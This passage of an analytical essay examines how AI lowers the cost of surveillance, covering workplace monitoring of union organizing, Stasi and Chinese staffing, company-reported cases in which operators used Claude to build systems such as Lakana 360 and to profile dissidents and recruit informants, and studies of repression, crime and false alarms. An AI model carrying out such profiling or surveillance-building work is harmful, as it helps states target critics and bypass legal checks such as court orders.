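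In 2020, Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, the grocery chain owned by Amazon, scored its stores on their risk of unionizing, using more than two dozen measures that included staff turnover and racial diversity. The scores did not rate individual workers, and they are not evidence that managers punished anyone. Vice reported the same year that Amazon staff were monitoring delivery drivers' private Facebook groups, including for plans to strike. Amazon responded that the monitoring did not meet its standards and had ended. The drivers were contractors, so it was doubtful that the act protected them.

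Other evidence shows only what software can do. Also in 2020, The Intercept reported that Facebook had promoted a feature of its workplace chat product that let employers block words, and had given "unionize" as an example. Equitable Growth warns that employers could use automated monitoring to detect organizing and punish it with low pay, which may be illegal. This warning is a reason to look for such cases, but it is not yet evidence that they are happening.

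Language models make organizing much easier to detect. A list of forbidden words would miss a message inviting a few colleagues to someone's house on Thursday to talk about schedules, but a model could flag it as possible organizing. At the prices given earlier, a small model could process 16,000 words a day from each of 10,000 employees for about $8,400 a year. Without mentioning unions, a manager could find the same grievances and the people voicing them by asking what employees are upset about, as Salesforce's chief executive does with Slack's AI.

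The law deters this poorly. Workers can rarely tell that software has read their messages, so employers are unlikely to be caught. The penalties are also low, because the act provides remedies such as reinstatement and back pay but no fines. In 2022 the labor board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, urged the board to presume monitoring illegal if, taken as a whole, it would tend to keep a reasonable employee from organizing. Her successor withdrew the proposal in 2025.

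## How security agencies replace analysts and engineers with AI

Governments that wanted to find their critics early have needed far more people to do it than any employer has. In October 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,015 full-time employees, or about one in 180 East Germans, according to the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's official handbook, *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*. Another 189,000 people, one for every 89 citizens, secretly informed for it, according to the Stasi-Mediathek.

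Many Stasi employees never handled a case. In the 1980s, 15 percent were officers who worked on political cases, while 22 percent were guards and almost 7 percent did typing. The staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982, and the department that tapped telephones almost quadrupled. In January 1983 the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered a freeze on staff numbers, but the Stasi kept growing slowly until 1987. His reasons for the freeze were the strained economy, a shrinking supply of young recruits and the security risk of having such a large staff.

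China spreads the work more widely. For his book *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimated its staffing from local government yearbooks. He told China Leadership Monitor that China would need about 8.5 million secret police to match East Germany's ratio, but its entire uniformed police force is about 2 million. Neighborhood committees, universities, state-owned companies and mostly unpaid informants do much of the remaining work. The table combines his estimates with figures for police-run informants from Chinascope's summary of his work.

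| Group | Number | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Stasi employees, 1989 | 91,015 | 1 in 180 |
| Stasi informants, 1989 | 189,000 | 1 in 89 |
| General informants in China | 9.8 to 15.4 million | 1 in 143 to 1 in 91 |
| Police-run informants in China | 1.4 to 1.8 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800 |
| People on Chinese watchlists | 7.3 to 12.7 million | 1 in 192 to 1 in 110 |

The police-run informants are the closest equivalent to the Stasi's. General informants mostly report on local troubles. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), Pei says that only about 3 percent of their information concerns political enemies, such as dissidents or followers of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement.

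Pei considers labor and organization more important to China's surveillance system than technology. Someone has to check where the people on watchlists are, and around sensitive dates local authorities may assign five people to watch one target. His evidence comes largely from the 2010s, before officials could use today's language models, so it is a good baseline but can't show which of these jobs AI has since taken over.

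### Software built by one person

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several accounts that people working for or with governments had used for surveillance. The company found and closed these accounts between January and July 2026. One belonged to a consultant in Mali who was probably working with the state intelligence service. The consultant used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in place of a team of engineers to build Lakana 360, a system that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks.

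The system collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognize a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people with the national biometric register. It can also write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Claude's main task was to design and program the software, while models on the agency's own computers run it.

Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. At the consultant's request, the part of the system that writes dossiers no longer checks for one by default, and it keeps its data indefinitely. Getting a court order takes time and lets a judge refuse. Without that step, producing another dossier takes the agency almost no effort.

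People still decided what the system should do, and the state still needed access to the phone companies' data. Officers choose which numbers to look up and how to act on the results. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, though Anthropic does not connect any of these cases to Lakana 360.

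An Iranian security unit in the city of Qom also used Claude to do its engineering work. The main tool was a Firefox browser extension disguised as a prayer-time lookup tool, which a member of the unit used to collect the identities of social media users in bulk. Other tools matched phone numbers and anonymous messaging accounts to names.

The unit's work fed into Arman, a case-management system that serves units across Iran. A person's file in Arman holds their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab labeled "action". Claude helped build tools for filling in and displaying these files, but officials still had to decide what action to take.

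### Files written by one office

At a Chinese intelligence desk covering religion, AI took over work that many teams of analysts once did. Anthropic says the desk is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. An operator gave Claude material in several languages and had it fill in Chinese templates for personal profiles, reports on leads and daily digests. The subjects included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile and an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. The templates included a space for "grab handles", weaknesses that officials could use to pressure a person.

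Anthropic gives the monthly figure only in its overview of trends and doesn't say how many analysts the desk used to employ. If the desk produces 2,000 investigations a month, one operator working alone would have about five minutes for each, so either most of them are short or nobody checks them closely. If each required Claude to read 50,000 words and write 2,000, a month's work would cost about $1,260 at the flagship prices given earlier, or $16 with a small model.

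According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi had almost 1,500 full-time staff covering churches, culture and the political underground in 1989. Of the 461 who worked at headquarters, more than 200 ran informants. The Chinese desk did a narrower job. Claude could translate, summarize and draft, but it had no access to what a cardinal said in private unless someone had recorded or reported it. People chose the targets and designed the templates, and other officials would have to apply the pressure.

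The second Iranian unit that Anthropic found belonged to an organization with seven departments and offices across the provinces. The organization claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. That is about 18 a day for a large staff, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the profiles involved Claude, so the number is weak evidence of what AI added.

The unit's social media work is better evidence. It used Claude to analyze 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. If the tweets averaged 30 words, a person would need about 310 hours to read them, which would cost $9,300 at $30 an hour. A small model could process them for 61 cents and a flagship model for $49. The two Iranian units checked candidates for official positions as well as the state's opponents.

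In one small operation, a Chinese contractor, probably working for government clients, used Claude to turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials. Claude also scored each article for political sensitivity, replaced terms such as "Taiwan government" with the official "Taiwan authorities", and formatted the briefing. This probably meant the contractor needed a few fewer employees. A person could read 30 articles of 800 words in about an hour and a half, so Claude did not let the state read anything it could not have read before.

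### From the file to the person

In other Chinese cases, the output was closer to an order. Police and state security officials used Claude for "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One city's cyber police unit used it to query a government surveillance database, track politically sensitive incidents and send daily reports to supervisors.

A police academy student with links to this unit used Claude to produce guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The guidance sorted people by the action officers were to take: stopping them from filing petitions (formal complaints to higher authorities), summoning them for coercive questioning, or closely monitoring their movements and communications.

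It is not known whether the police acted on the list. If they did, officers themselves had to find, question and follow the ten people. Claude decided, or at least suggested, how each person should be treated, and a supervisor with no time to check the reasoning might have passed the list on.

A local state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad. It also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Someone would still have had to go there to photograph or confront the marchers. The bureau turned its methods into an AI manual so that other staff could repeat the work.

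Pei considers informants the hardest part of the Chinese system to evade, and AI can help recruit them. One operator, whose work served the Chinese government's aims, knew no Arabic but used Claude to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units there. Claude helped identify people with money troubles or relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. It drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in.

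The operator offered some of these people payment, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone accepted. Claude declined several requests, including one for covert interrogation. Security officers in Xinjiang would have had to carry out any threat against relatives there. AI replaced the interpreter and some of the recruiter's expertise, but the approach still relied on a loss caused by the state.

### After Anthropic closed the accounts

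Anthropic banned the accounts in all of these cases. The effect of each ban depended on whether the operation still needed Claude day to day. The religious affairs desk and the bureau writing daily briefings did, so the bans should have interrupted their work until they found another model. They presumably kept the files they had already produced, and the bureau also had its manual, much of which might work with a different model.

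The Malian agency lost much less. Lakana 360 was already running on its own computers with local models, so the ban stopped the consultant from using Claude to improve the system but did not shut it down. The Qom unit had also released its browser extension before it was banned. Anthropic could refuse to help repair or update the extension, but it had no control over copies already in use, or over Arman.

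Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) that some other users switched to open-source models after a ban, when Anthropic's enforcement became too much trouble. Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, so a government would not need the best model available to replace Claude.

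OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports also described police running AI models, especially Chinese ones, on their own systems.

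Account bans can still cost an agency money, because it must buy or rent computers to run a local model and may need engineers to maintain it. But once the agency runs the model itself, no AI company can see what it is doing or cut it off.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical of misuse, so we can't infer from them how many security agencies use AI or how much labor the average agency saves. Several of the most striking details, including the 6,388 profiles, are users' claims about themselves, and officials and contractors have reasons to exaggerate their output.

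The company is sometimes unsure who the users were. It had low confidence that the operator in the Syrian case was a contractor for Chinese state security, and medium confidence that the producer of the news briefings was a contractor rather than a government office. The company also benefits from appearing vigilant, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs.

In one of the less advanced cases, Anthropic closed an account used to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, apparently for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial intelligence company. The platform was still at the pilot stage. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a similar S2T product from a brochure in leaked Colombian military files, which gives some support to Anthropic's description of what the company was trying to sell.

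The selection may also understate how much agencies use AI. Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service, and a careful agency has good reason not to send secret files to an American company. The operations that OpenAI glimpsed through the edited status reports ran partly on Chinese models. An agency that used only such models would not appear in either company's publications.

OpenAI's findings suggest a smaller reduction in staff than in the religious affairs case. The Chinese police operations described in the status reports employed at least hundreds of people and used thousands of fake accounts. Their tactics included filing abusive complaints against dissidents' social media accounts and impersonating American officials to frighten critics. AI may have helped the staff do more of this work, but it had not replaced them.

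An earlier study, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), found that Chinese users typically asked ChatGPT to help design or promote monitoring tools, not to do the monitoring. One asked for help with a proposal for a tool that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of trips by Uyghurs the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built it. The company called its findings a "limited snapshot" and thought they reflected individual users rather than large institutions.

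Anthropic's 2026 cases include working systems and daily reports, which may mean that agencies moved from planning to routine use within a year. But Anthropic and OpenAI have different users and choose what to publish, which could also explain the difference between their cases. In June 2026 OpenAI was still finding people who wanted help with design. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) mentions accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to help design social media monitoring systems.

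Academic researchers don't share the companies' interests, but they see less of how the systems are used day to day. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six government AI systems using procurement notices, investigative reporting, technical audits and other public sources. The six include China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera, as well as systems in democracies. The paper finds that combining administrative records for police use was one of the main features that made such systems useful for repression. Lakana 360 and Arman fit this pattern because they link what people say or do to official identity records.

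Sania and colleagues also write that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labor of surveillance, but they cite earlier research for this rather than measuring it themselves. They acknowledge that the public can find out only so much about secret systems. Pei raises the same problem with China, where most research on surveillance technology relies on government purchasing records. Those records can show that a city owns cameras, but not what officials do with the footage. AI companies can see some of that use, so their accounts are valuable despite the problems with selection.

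The companies observed people using AI to do the work of analysts, translators and programmers in security agencies, which is good evidence that it can do those jobs. The evidence that whole teams have disappeared is much weaker, and comes mainly from one desk whose former size is unknown.

### Whether the targets change

Klein thinks AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Most of Anthropic's cases support this view. Chinese agencies were watching Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong followers and Hong Kong democrats, and Iranian units opponents of the regime. The people named for "control" also resemble those on existing watchlists, which Pei says include repeat petitioners.

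However, investigators recognize state surveillance partly by its familiar targets. An account that profiles Uyghur activists in official Chinese vocabulary is easy to attribute to China, while one that profiles ordinary people with no known politics could look like market research. Anthropic's cases would therefore probably show the usual targets even if governments had begun watching others too.

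Low-cost automated reading also makes it easier for the authorities to find critics they don't yet know about. Pei thinks the biggest limitation of the Chinese system is that it watches known threats but can't foresee new ones. The Iranian unit that searched tweets for opposition accounts was looking for the same kind of person as before, but it could find individuals who were not yet on any list. Lakana 360 goes further by collecting records on almost everyone with a phone, so the agency can choose its targets later.

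Pei thinks the Chinese system could be overwhelmed if another 1 percent of the population began protesting or doing other things the authorities consider threatening. AI would relieve only part of that strain. Suppose the watchlists hold 10 million people and the state already has their words in digital form. At $0.84 per person a year, a small model could read everything they say for $8.4 million, and doubling the lists would cost only another $8.4 million a year.

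Following people is much harder to expand. If the authorities assigned five-person teams to 1 percent of the 10 million people on the lists around a sensitive date, they would need 500,000 watchers, and doubling the lists would raise that to a million. They could stay at 500,000 by having AI rank the 20 million and following only the top 0.5 percent, provided the ranking picked out the right people.

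## What cheaper surveillance does to protest, repression and crime

An agency may be able to profile thousands of people a month without preventing any protests. Some of the best evidence on whether surveillance prevents protest comes from facial recognition, an older technology that Chinese police bought in large quantities during the 2010s. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared these purchases with local unrest and found that each affected the other.

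### Unrest and police purchases

The researchers searched almost 3 million Chinese government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019 and found 28,023 in which security agencies bought from facial recognition firms. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database compiled from news reports, which contained 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

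Local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When a prefecture (an area below the level of a province) had about 18 more unrest events in a quarter (one standard deviation), security contracts rose by about 0.7 in the next quarter (0.20 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

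A fast-growing city might have more protests and also more money for its police, so Beraja and colleagues looked for a cause of unrest that had nothing to do with police budgets. They chose the weather. A thunderstorm may keep people at home on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, but no police force buys facial recognition because of thunder. The method had three steps:

1. The researchers collected 18 daily weather measures, such as rain, wind and visibility, from 260 weather stations.
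2. A statistical procedure selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day.
3. The researchers then estimated how purchases responded to the part of the unrest that the weather predicted.

This gave a larger effect, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, or about 1.3 contracts. But the procedure splits the data at random, and the median across 100 splits was 0.24, so the true effect may be closer to the simpler estimate. Bad weather could also affect police budgets by damaging the local economy, but adjusting for local income and government revenue hardly changed the result.

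Security agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. In the year after they bought facial recognition, they hired fewer police, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

Police buy facial-recognition software where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make the software appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested if weather that favors unrest leads to less of it in places that already own more of the software. Where the stock of software was one standard deviation larger, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. A larger combined stock of software and cameras cut the effect by at least half.

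Cameras without facial recognition software made no detectable difference, probably because it is hard to find a protester in footage that nobody can search. The software makes it more likely that someone who would otherwise be anonymous in a crowd is detected.

The evidence that the software reduces unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases. Some estimates for software alone are significant only at the looser 10 percent level. The police did not buy at random, and a prefecture with a lot of facial recognition may also repress people in other ways. But facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect on unrest, and adjusting for police hiring did not change the result.

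GDELT relies on news reports, so an apparent fall in unrest could partly reflect reduced reporting. But the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so reduced reporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Only about a quarter of the events were protests. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

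The effect may also fade. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more carefully, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of disobeying. König made a similar point about monitored employees.

### What the suppliers gained

Facial recognition firms benefited from unrest. In the two years after winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues think access to police data, such as street video, helped the firms train better software.

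The firms that supplied the police may also have benefited from political connections or from having a government customer, so the researchers compared them with firms that won contracts from other public bodies in the same places. The police suppliers still did clearly better in most of these comparisons. They were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, although very few firms exported.

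Repression and innovation can therefore reinforce each other, whereas economists have often expected growth to make autocracies more liberal because richer citizens demand more rights. Unrest leads the police to buy software, suppliers use police data to improve it, and the better software makes the next protest easier to suppress. Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers, suggested limits to this cycle in Laursen (2023), *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*. Talented people may leave an autocracy, foreign investors may avoid it, and work on repression may draw effort away from other technologies. The study found no harm to other facial recognition firms, but it did not examine other fields.

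### Why language models may have different effects

The purchase records end in 2019, before police could use today's language models. These models might prevent more unrest than facial recognition does, because they can search what people write for signs of a protest before anyone reaches the street. But they might also prevent less, because people can avoid writing about politics more easily than they can avoid showing their faces.

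The benefit to local industry could be smaller too. Chinese facial recognition firms gained from police video they could not easily get elsewhere, but the consultant in Mali built a national surveillance system with an American company's model. When asked about other kinds of AI, Yuchtman told Laursen that the answer "will need to come from future work".

### Selling the technology abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues searched company websites and news reports for international sales of surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The table shows the average number of deals per buyer country among the 100 largest economies.

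| Seller | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much overall, perhaps because they are richer. But the researchers estimated that being a weak democracy or autocracy raised a country's chance of buying from China by 22 percentage points, after adjusting for factors such as income and distance and comparing surveillance AI with other advanced technologies. American sales showed no such pattern, and Chinese foreign aid did not explain the pattern in China's sales.

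Weak democracies and autocracies were especially likely to buy surveillance software from China in years with more unrest. Strong democracies did not show this pattern, and unrest did not increase imports of other advanced Chinese technologies. The purchases also coincided with less fair elections and other signs of weakening institutions. A government cracking down may buy surveillance software and rig elections at the same time, so this correlation does not show that the software made elections less fair.

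The data on deals came mostly from companies' own announcements, which rarely show how a buyer used the technology. American firms may also have kept quiet about sales to autocracies, but Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they compared China with the rest of the world excluding the United States.

### Arrests in place of benefits

Facial recognition may prevent protests, but a ruler can also prevent them by giving people less to protest about. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) models how surveillance changes the ruler's choice between repression and concessions. The ruler faces a few radicals, who organize protests and are expensive to win over, and many moderates, who are cheaper to satisfy. A protest is dangerous only if both groups take part, but people hide their views, so the ruler cannot easily tell who the radicals are.

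A ruler who cannot find the radicals pays for benefits for everyone, such as welfare and health care, to keep moderates from joining protests. Xu calls this buying of political support co-optation. Once surveillance makes the radicals easy enough to find, arresting them becomes cheaper than providing benefits.

Suppose an uprising would cost the ruler 4 million. The ruler could reliably prevent it by spending 1 million on public benefits. A police campaign would cost 200,000, but it would work only if the police found the organizers.

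| Chance of finding the organizers | Expected cost of the police campaign | Cost of benefits | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 million | 1 million | Benefits |
| 80% | 1 million | 1 million | Either |
| 90% | 600,000 | 1 million | Police campaign |

At 90 percent, the ruler saves 400,000 by switching to arrests, while the public loses benefits that cost 1 million. Most of the people who lose them would never have organized anything. They received the benefits because the ruler could not tell them apart from people who might.

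### What happened in Chinese counties

Xu tested the model on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached different parts of China at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at places such as hotels, stations and internet cafés. If a person on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted local police, who could stop the trip. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties and districts received in three waves between 2008 and 2012.

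The table shows how places with each system changed compared with places that did not yet have it.

| Outcome | System | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Local security spending | Databases and identity checks | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
| Welfare spending per county | Databases and identity checks | About 31 million yuan lower |
| Agricultural spending per county | Databases and identity checks | About 10 million yuan lower |
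| Political arrests per county per year | Street cameras | About 0.1 higher |
| Hospital beds | Street cameras | 2.4% lower |

The average county arrested only 0.13 political activists a year, so an increase of 0.1 nearly doubled the number. The increase persisted when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where political arrests are most common, though one estimate was smaller. Spending on welfare and agriculture still grew in places with the surveillance system, but more slowly than elsewhere.

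Xu argues that higher police spending, which would leave counties less money for everything else, does not fully explain the shortfall in benefits. The shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending.

The evidence on arrests is stronger than the evidence on benefits. Education spending and the number of welfare centers did not clearly change. Xu also used crop production as a sign of government support for farming, and production grew more slowly in counties with cameras. But those counties may have been turning farmland into towns, which would reduce harvests whatever the government spent.

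By 2017, police were making similar numbers of political arrests in counties with and without the cameras. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

### Whether precise repression spares bystanders

A government that can identify its opponents has less reason to shoot into crowds or punish whole villages. Indiscriminate violence can turn bystanders into opponents, damage the economy and bring foreign sanctions. Xu cites Dimitrov and Sassoon, who found that communist Bulgaria replaced mass repression with surveillance and targeted repression as its security service learned more about individual citizens. Xu accepts that surveillance can reduce violence, because police can stop a protest before it starts.

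Better information helps bystanders if rulers use it in place of mass violence, as seems to have happened in Bulgaria. It harms them if rulers use it in place of welfare or concessions, as seems to have happened in the Chinese counties. Xu argues that most stable dictatorships today seldom use mass violence for everyday control, which would make the loss of benefits the more common result. In a crisis, though, a ruler might still choose between arresting a few organizers and attacking a whole crowd, and better information could then save lives.

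Surveillance can also harm bystanders who are never arrested and never lose benefits. If it stops a protest against a polluting factory, everyone nearby keeps breathing the fumes. In a talk described in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported that both digital and in-person surveillance deter political participation. He said digital surveillance can expand quickly without much resistance because people find it less intrusive.

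### The long-run effects of the Stasi

Stasi surveillance seems to have harmed East German communities long after it ended. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) estimates the damage from regional differences in the number of informants. It compares areas on either side of administrative borders where the density of informants changed, because nearby places can have similar histories and economies.

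Lichter and colleagues found that after German reunification, people in areas that had had more Stasi informants trusted others and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. According to IZA's *The long shadow of Stasi spying*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, they were less trusting of strangers, more inclined to retaliate when treated badly, and less likely to vote.

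According to IZA, records from before the Stasi existed showed no sign that it had sent more informants to regions that were traditionally more liberal or more productive.

These results may not carry over to AI. Stasi informants were often colleagues, neighbors or friends, so anyone who suspected surveillance had reason to distrust the people around them. Software that reads messages gives people less reason to suspect one another, so it might do less damage to trust between them. It could still damage trust in institutions. Governments that use such software often use informants too, and an informant recruited with the help of AI can betray a friend just as the Stasi's informants did.

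### Cameras, facial recognition and crime

Surveillance can also deter people who rob or cheat others. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 40 years of evaluations of camera systems. Crime fell by about 13 percent in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, at about 37 percent, but cameras had no clear effect on violent crime.

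Camera systems worked better when staff actively monitored them. Cheap AI could therefore make existing cameras more effective against theft, just as facial recognition seems to have made Chinese cameras more effective against unrest. But most of the evaluations predate such software, and a model that misses what a guard would notice might not have the same effect.

Cameras also help the police investigate crimes. *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (Ashby, 2017) examined about 250,000 crimes on British railways between 2011 and 2015. Investigators had footage in 45 percent of all cases and found it useful in 29 percent of all cases. They solved most types of crime more often when they had useful footage. Railway stations have unusually many cameras, so the benefit is probably smaller on an ordinary street.

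Evidence on facial recognition and crime is thinner. *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (Johnson et al., 2024) covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It found that police use of facial recognition was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, without larger racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. But cities chose when to adopt the technology and may have improved their policing in other ways at the same time.

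### Catching tax evaders

The benefits of better information are especially clear in taxation. American employers report wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and withhold tax from them, but a trader who takes cash may be the only person who knows what she earned. The IRS estimated how much income people failed to report in the tax years 2014 to 2016.

| What the IRS learns from others | Share of income misreported |
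|---|---|
| Substantial information, with tax withheld | 1% |
| Substantial information, no tax withheld | 6% |
| Some information | 15% |
| Little or no information | 55% |

People who want to cheat may choose work that is hard to check, so monitoring may not explain all of these differences. An experiment in Denmark gives better evidence that the tax authority's information affects cheating. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the tax authority to audit a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers, and later sent letters threatening some of them with an audit. Audits and threats raised the income that people reported themselves, but had no effect on income that employers or banks had already reported, which people had almost no opportunity to hide.

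In São Paulo, Brazil, the government recruited customers to monitor shops. It gave them tax rebates and lottery tickets for asking for receipts, and let them check online whether the shop had reported the sale. In *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, Naritomi (2019) found that the program raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21 percent over four years. Honest shopkeepers gained too, because fewer of their rivals evaded tax.

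### Who sets the targets and who can remove the watcher

The same camera network can identify a robber or a protester. Beraja and Yuchtman (2025) point out in *Generalized Disruption* that it can also reduce traffic jams and help ambulances arrive sooner. They conclude that the effect on people's welfare depends on the aims of those who control the state.

In the tax examples, legislators decide who is monitored by writing a general rule. Everyone with taxable income has to report it, and taxpayers can usually see what the authorities know and challenge mistakes. Chinese police, by contrast, put individuals on watchlists for their politics or petitions, and those people may never learn why. Legislators can write an unjust rule, but it is harder for them to target one critic with a rule that also applies to their supporters.

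People can also judge surveillance for themselves if they can remove the officials who run it. Italy used aerial photographs to find more than 2 million plots with buildings missing from its tax records. Casaburi and Troiano's *Ghost-House Busters* (2016) found that voters rewarded local politicians for the program, with incumbents' reelection rates 4.8 percent higher where it was one standard deviation more intensive. In 2019, by contrast, San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition, but in a Pew survey of Americans cited by Laursen, 46 percent thought police use of it was a good idea and 27 percent a bad one.

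Chinese citizens have had some success against private companies that use facial recognition. After lawsuits over its use in places such as zoos, regulators proposed rules in 2023. But the draft let security forces identify people without permission, and residents cannot vote out the officials in charge of those forces.

But elections do not guarantee good oversight. Sania and colleagues found many of the same weaknesses in democracies and autocracies, although they had expected the features that make AI useful for repression to differ greatly between the two. These weaknesses included rules that failed to deter misuse and human checks that staff did not carry out properly. What officials do with a surveillance system can go unnoticed even in a democracy that has the power to remove it.

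After a surveillance system is installed, voters can lose the power to remove the officials who control it. Weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and their elections tended to become less fair at around the same time. A city whose residents can vote out their mayor may install cameras to catch car thieves, and a later government may use those cameras against the opposition.

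## False alarms, evasion and self-censorship

Surveillance helps a government or an employer only if it picks out the right people. When those people are rare, even accurate software mostly flags others by mistake. People who expect software to read their messages also change what they write, so the government or employer can end up with more records but a worse idea of what they think.

### Why most flags can be wrong

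Suppose a security agency searches 10 million people for 1,000 who are planning violence. Its software catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 990 people who are planning violence and about 50,000 who are not (false positives), so only about 2 percent of its flags are correct. Most flags are wrong, even though the software makes few mistakes per person, because the base rate, the share of the population planning violence, is just one in 10,000.

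A flag is still informative, because a flagged person is almost 200 times as likely to be a target as someone picked at random. If analysts paid $30 an hour spent 15 minutes on each flag, checking them all would cost about $380,000, which the agency might consider cheap for finding 990 violent people. The harm comes when officials treat a flag as proof, for example by freezing the bank account of everyone flagged.

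With the same error rates, most flags are correct when the misconduct is common. If 1,000 of a company's 10,000 workers are padding their expenses, the software flags 990 of them and 45 honest colleagues, so 96 percent of its flags are right. Cheap monitoring therefore flags common, petty misconduct more reliably than the rare, serious threats that governments often cite to justify it.

Software that flags potential threats usually gives each person a score, and officials choose the threshold for a flag. Suppose an agency monitors 10 million innocent people and 1,000 violent ones. A strict threshold might wrongly flag only 0.01 percent of the innocent people but catch only 60 percent of the violent ones. The agency would then have 600 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, and would miss 400 violent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice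 of threshold the autocrat's calibration dilemma, because a low threshold angers innocent people and a high one misses real opponents.

They go too far in arguing that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, because lower error rates do change it. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 and still caught 99 percent of targets, about 91 percent of its flags would be right. Face recognition already does better than that in ideal conditions. The best system in a US government test wrongly matched two mugshots once in a million comparisons and missed one true match in 500, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

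But developers can train and test software that matches a face to a photo on file against known correct answers, whereas nobody can look up whether a citizen with no record will join a protest next year. Anastasopoulos and Lian make the same distinction, and their argument is much stronger for predictions like this.

### When the second check repeats the first

The agency could run every flag through a second system. If that system has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, it wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of the innocent people the first system flagged. The table shows what happens if it repeats some of the first system's mistakes.

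| Second check | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 50,000 | 2% |
| Makes independent mistakes | 980 | 250 | 80% |
| Repeats 5% of the first system's false flags | 980 | 2,500 | 28% |
| Repeats 50% of the first system's false flags | 980 | 25,000 | 4% |

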